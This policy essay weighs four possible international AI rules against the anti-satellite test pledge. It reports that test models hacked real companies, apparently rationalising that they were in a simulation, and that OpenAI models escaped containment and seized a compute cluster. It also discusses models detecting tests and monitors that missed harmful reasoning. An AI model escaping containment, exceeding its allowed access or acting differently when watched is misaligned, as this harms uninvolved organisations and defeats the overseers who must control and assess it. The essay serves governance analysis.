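In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had instead concluded that the models were reckless and biased towards interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

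Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during exercises run by Irregular, the testing firm also involved in Anthropic's incidents. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

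According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of a closed environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A mistaken connection does not explain this case, and a rule against connected tests would not have covered it, since OpenAI had meant to keep the models inside.

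In one respect, these incidents are the closest AI has come to satellite debris. The companies that suffered had no part in the tests and no quarrel with the testers, who gained nothing from the damage. But every destructive satellite test makes debris, while a hacking test connected to the internet usually does no harm. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and the three incidents it found came from six of them, or about one in 23,500. A connected test is more like a missile flight that passes close to other people's satellites. Most such flights would hit nothing, but a ban would be worthwhile because of the few that did.

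The damage is also easier to repair. A company can change its passwords and restore deleted records from a backup, although it can't make leaked data secret again. The tester risks mainly its reputation and legal position, whereas Russia's 2021 test endangered its own cosmonauts.

The comparison with anti-satellite tests fails on visibility, because AI incidents can go unnoticed. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Anthropic found out only by searching its own records, and its first search missed the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Google's incidents happened in May, Irregular told the developers in late July, and Google publicly confirmed them on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them.

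Without outside observers, such a rule would rely on developers to report themselves. They have done so this year, partly because each disclosure made it look worse for other companies to stay silent. If one country's test agent broke into the other's systems, the United States and China might also use the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

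Another weakness of the rule is that most of these breaches were accidents. Nobody at Anthropic decided to connect the models to the internet. A pledge can't stop a mistake, although it might make companies check their settings more carefully. A mistake ended the restraint on bombing cities in 1940, so a hacking rule would need an agreed way to treat a company that broke it by accident and admitted it.

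Isolating a test costs little money, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But some testers want the model to have internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so an isolated test may understate what a model can do. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

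A sealed test may also look fake to the model. In a November study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the surroundings look artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anti-satellite weapons don't raise this problem, because a state can learn nearly everything it needs by intercepting missiles.

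Anthropic's follow-up suggests that sealed tests still work to a degree. Anthropic built a closed imitation of the Mythos 5 incident. In this test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on a real network.

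The easiest way around the draft is to call the same exercise training or ordinary software work. The 2026 exercises were dangerous because a model had its safeguards off and a path to other people's computers, so the rule should name those conditions: *Each party commits not to run an AI agent without its safeguards against hacking on any computer that can reach a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.* Testers could still attack volunteers' networks, but they would have to stop giving such agents the open internet, as the British institute did.

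Some evaluators would prefer to keep the connection and block dangerous actions as they happen. METR is working on a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic found that its blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the 2026 incidents. Its monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

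### Publishing the weights of dangerous models

*Each party commits not to publish, or let its companies publish, the weights of an AI model above an agreed level of danger.*

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Publishing them is in some ways the AI act most like destroying a satellite. It happens publicly, at a particular moment, and the developer normally puts its name on the model because it wants the credit. Nobody can undo either act, because fragments from China's 2007 test may stay in orbit for decades, and copies of a model will stay on private computers for as long as somebody wants to keep them.

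The difficult part of this rule is its threshold, "above an agreed level of danger". The satellite pledge needs no threshold because it covers tests at every altitude. An AI rule can't avoid one by banning every release, because developers have published many models that are useful and nearly harmless.

Researchers have disagreed for years about when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models would soon be too risky to publish, and suggested releasing them in stages or giving vetted researchers access instead. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines and other tools. They also listed benefits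 of open models, such as independent research and less concentration of power. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

All three wrote before models were very good at hacking. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in spring 2026 that its new Mythos model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking that the company could release it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Later in the year Anthropic was selling newer models to the public with filters against misuse. A developer that keeps its weights private can release a model to trusted users first, then to everyone else, and tighten its filters at any time, but it loses this control if it publishes the weights.

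The marginal-risk argument still applies when criminals can already get similar help from another open model, because one more release then adds little risk. By the same reasoning, the first open model to reach a new level of capability adds a lot, so a rule would matter most for that release. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the rule would have to be ready before anyone had seen much harm.

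A ban on open release would mainly hurt Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their best models, so they would lose nothing. The developers of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and open release is a large part of how they compete. It wins them users abroad who would not send their data to a Chinese company, and it lets other firms supply the computing. China would have the same complaint about a ban that it had about the satellite pledge.

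Washington would probably like such a rule, since it would mainly restrict Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence against them was for American companies to keep their lead. China might agree if it came to fear its own open models, which could help criminals and dissidents at home as easily as anyone abroad. Otherwise the United States would have to offer something in return, such as chips.

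A threshold based on training compute is the easiest to measure, but *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it only to select models for closer examination. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, also treats a threshold as a filter and calls for a way to update it. Under this approach, developers would need to have models from large training runs tested, and the results would determine whether they could publish the weights.

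Somebody then has to run the test. Fortune reports that the US Commerce Department signed agreements in May to evaluate the strongest models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Chinese and American developers are unlikely to accept a verdict from the other country's agency. A joint test would also be awkward, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions that neither government would want to show the other.

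Developers could get around the rule by splitting the release. A company could publish a model just below the threshold, and a few weeks later someone could post a small add-on or a set of training data that lifts it above. Qi and colleagues showed that further training can be very cheap. The rule should therefore cover *any model that evaluators can bring to the agreed level of danger with a set amount of further training*. Developers could still publish legitimately by removing dangerous biology from the training data beforehand, as O'Brien and colleagues did, though this would not work for hacking.

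### Nuclear launches and major military operations

*Each party commits not to let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon or begin a major military operation.*

Governments have already made some progress on the nuclear half. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had said much the same about their own forces in 2022, but China's agreement was new. The two presidents did not explain what human control requires or propose a way to verify it.

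The second half dates from a meeting between President Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

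These rules differ. The first covers every military decision, which would include a missile-defence battery's choice of which incoming missile to shoot. Armed forces automate that choice because people are too slow. The other two rules do not restrict it and apply only to something "major", which Bessent did not define. He also said "involved" where the 2024 statement said "control". "Involved" is a weaker requirement, because an officer can meet it by pressing a button when a screen prompts him.

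The Reuters report relies on Bessent's statements in that interview and cites no written text. It says the agreement requires "other safeguards" besides human involvement, but does not list them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If no agreed text exists, each government can decide for itself what it promised. The 2024 sentence is also vague, but both sides published it.

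A nuclear launch is a discrete event that infrared satellites would detect within minutes. But the rule forbids a way of making the launch decision, which happens in a command post that satellites can't observe. A state could break the rule for years by installing a system able to launch without a human order, and nobody outside would know until it fired. When a state destroys a satellite, the breach and the harm happen together, but here the breach might come a decade before the harm.

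Most leaders will find this half of the rule easy to accept, because they have good reasons to keep the nuclear decision for themselves. Some may still be tempted to automate it. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter to make sure that its missiles would still be launched. Perimeter left the last decision to officers in a protected bunker, but a government that feared a sudden strike by faster weapons might consider removing those officers.

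AI is harder to give up in major operations, because commanders expect it to help them plan and act faster than the enemy. UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, show how slowly governments agree on limits when the military value is high. Diplomats have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked towards a text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies can't use in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

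The expert group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia or the United States, can block its decisions. Its mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026, and it left open whether the agreement would be binding. Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution, which passed easily. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

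The obvious way to evade a rule requiring a human decision is to have an officer who trusts an AI system, because it is usually right, approve its recommended attack in a few seconds. The government can then say truthfully that a human decided. It would help if the rule specified what that person must have: *Only a person with the authority, information and time to refuse may order the launch of a nuclear weapon or the start of a major military operation.* Outsiders still couldn't check this from a distance, but officers would know whether they really could refuse, and a government that wrote the words into its own regulations would find them harder to ignore.

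### AI research without human oversight

*Each party commits not to let AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human oversight.*

This rule would ban recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces the next. Of the four draft rules, it addresses the largest danger and is the hardest to write as a ban on a specific act. People don't agree on what would count as breaking it.

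The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 drew the line at a system that can improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They forecast in November that this will probably happen during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

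An economist would add a fourth definition, based on whether AI progress sustains itself. METR's notes describe a paper that models when the feedback becomes strong enough for this to happen. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose each unit of progress makes AI good enough to produce *k* further units. One unit of human progress then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … units, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5 the total is 2, and with *k* at 0.9 it is 10. When *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit. An evaluator who could measure *k* only to within 0.2 could not tell from a measurement of 0.9 whether *k* was safely below 1 or already above it.

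A company can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but the company still employs its researchers and presumably wants to keep them.

METR has found that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. Once models can do nearly all of these tasks, the tasks no longer show how good the models are. Longer tasks are expensive to time because skilled people must be paid to work on them for weeks.

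The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. They did worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing what to investigate next also takes judgement, and it is the part of research that AI would have to take over before humans became unnecessary.

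Other evidence on research judgement points the opposite way. IFP cites an Anthropic project in which the company's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days they improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers managed 23 per cent. That result comes from one project with a measurable goal, so it may be weak evidence of how well models choose goals. But a government deciding whether a company had crossed the line would have both findings to consider.

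Measures of speed also differ. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's notes, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that AI makes an individual researcher more than twice as fast. But counting code can mislead, since METR also found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test.

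A company's own assurance doesn't settle the question. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. An outside review doesn't settle the question either if the company is allowed to redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

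So the act is neither discrete nor visible. The harm is uncertain too, because nobody has yet seen automated research lead to a loss of control. If it did, a good part of the expected damage would fall on the developer itself. How much companies would give up depends on what "oversight" means. If it means that a person can look at the work, every company already complies and gives up nothing. If it means that a person must understand and approve each step, the rule would remove most of the speed that companies want from AI.

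Some proposals take a middle course. IFP proposes that experts list the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, with a threshold for each. When a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to selling existing AI or making the research safer. IFP notes that progress under such a rule might still be much faster than today's. It also wants Washington to work on guidelines with Beijing through their AI dialogue and to fund tools to verify compliance. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the Oxford research group Forethought, suggests speed limits on development and a requirement that an outside body approve any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly.

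The draft rule would be easy to evade because one employee could approve everything. An employee who approved 500 AI-planned experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each, and the company could still say that a human had overseen them all. Outside approval would help, but an outside reviewer might get no more time than the employee did.

It would be more useful to measure how companies use their computing than to judge their oversight. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least, say, 70 per cent of their computing to run models for outside users and 25 per cent for safety research that others can see. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. With those figures, the rule could read: *Each party will ensure that its frontier developers use no more than 5 per cent of their computing to make models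 more capable.* A company that now uses a hypothetical 60 per cent for such work would have to cut that share to a twelfth of its current level.

Companies would look for ways around the revised rule too, for instance by labelling research as safety work, and the AI Futures Project would keep measuring capabilities to see whether the limit was working. The rule now limits how fast a company may build the technology, whether humans or AI systems do the research. Rewording the rule so that auditors could check it turned a ban on an act into a capability limit, with the costs and inspectors that such a limit requires.

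### The four rules against the five features

The ratings below are rough judgements about the four rules as first drafted. "Strong" means the act resembles destroying a satellite in that respect, and "weak" means it hardly does.

| Feature | Hacking tests connected to outside systems | Publishing the weights of dangerous models | AI deciding on nuclear launches or major operations | AI research without human oversight |
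|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Strong. A test has an outside connection or it doesn't. | Partial. Publication is a single event, but danger is a matter of degree. | Partial. A launch is a single event, but "major" has no clear meaning. | Weak. AI takes over research little by little. |
| Visible | Weak. Some victims noticed nothing, and developers found the breaches in old records. | Strong. Anyone can download the model. | Weak. Outsiders see the attack and not who or what decided on it. | Weak. The work happens inside companies, which keep the best evidence secret. |
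| Attributable | Partial. The tester's records identify the culprit, but the victim may have no clue. | Strong. Developers nearly always sign their releases, though a thief would not. | Partial. Other states could trace a launch but not the part AI played. | Partial. Few companies could do it, but proof would need access to them. |
| Harmful to bystanders and the actor | Partial. Harm to bystanders is real but rare, and the tester mostly loses reputation. | Partial. Criminals could use the model against anyone, but how much it adds is disputed. | Strong. A nuclear war would be a disaster for the state that began it and for everyone else. | Partial. The harm could be enormous, but it hasn't happened. |
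| Easy to give up | Strong. Sealing a test is cheap, though it makes the test less realistic. | Weak. Chinese developers rely on open release, while their closed American rivals would lose nothing. | Partial. Leaders want to keep the nuclear decision, but commanders want faster operations. | Weak. Any version strict enough to matter would slow the companies' most valuable work. |
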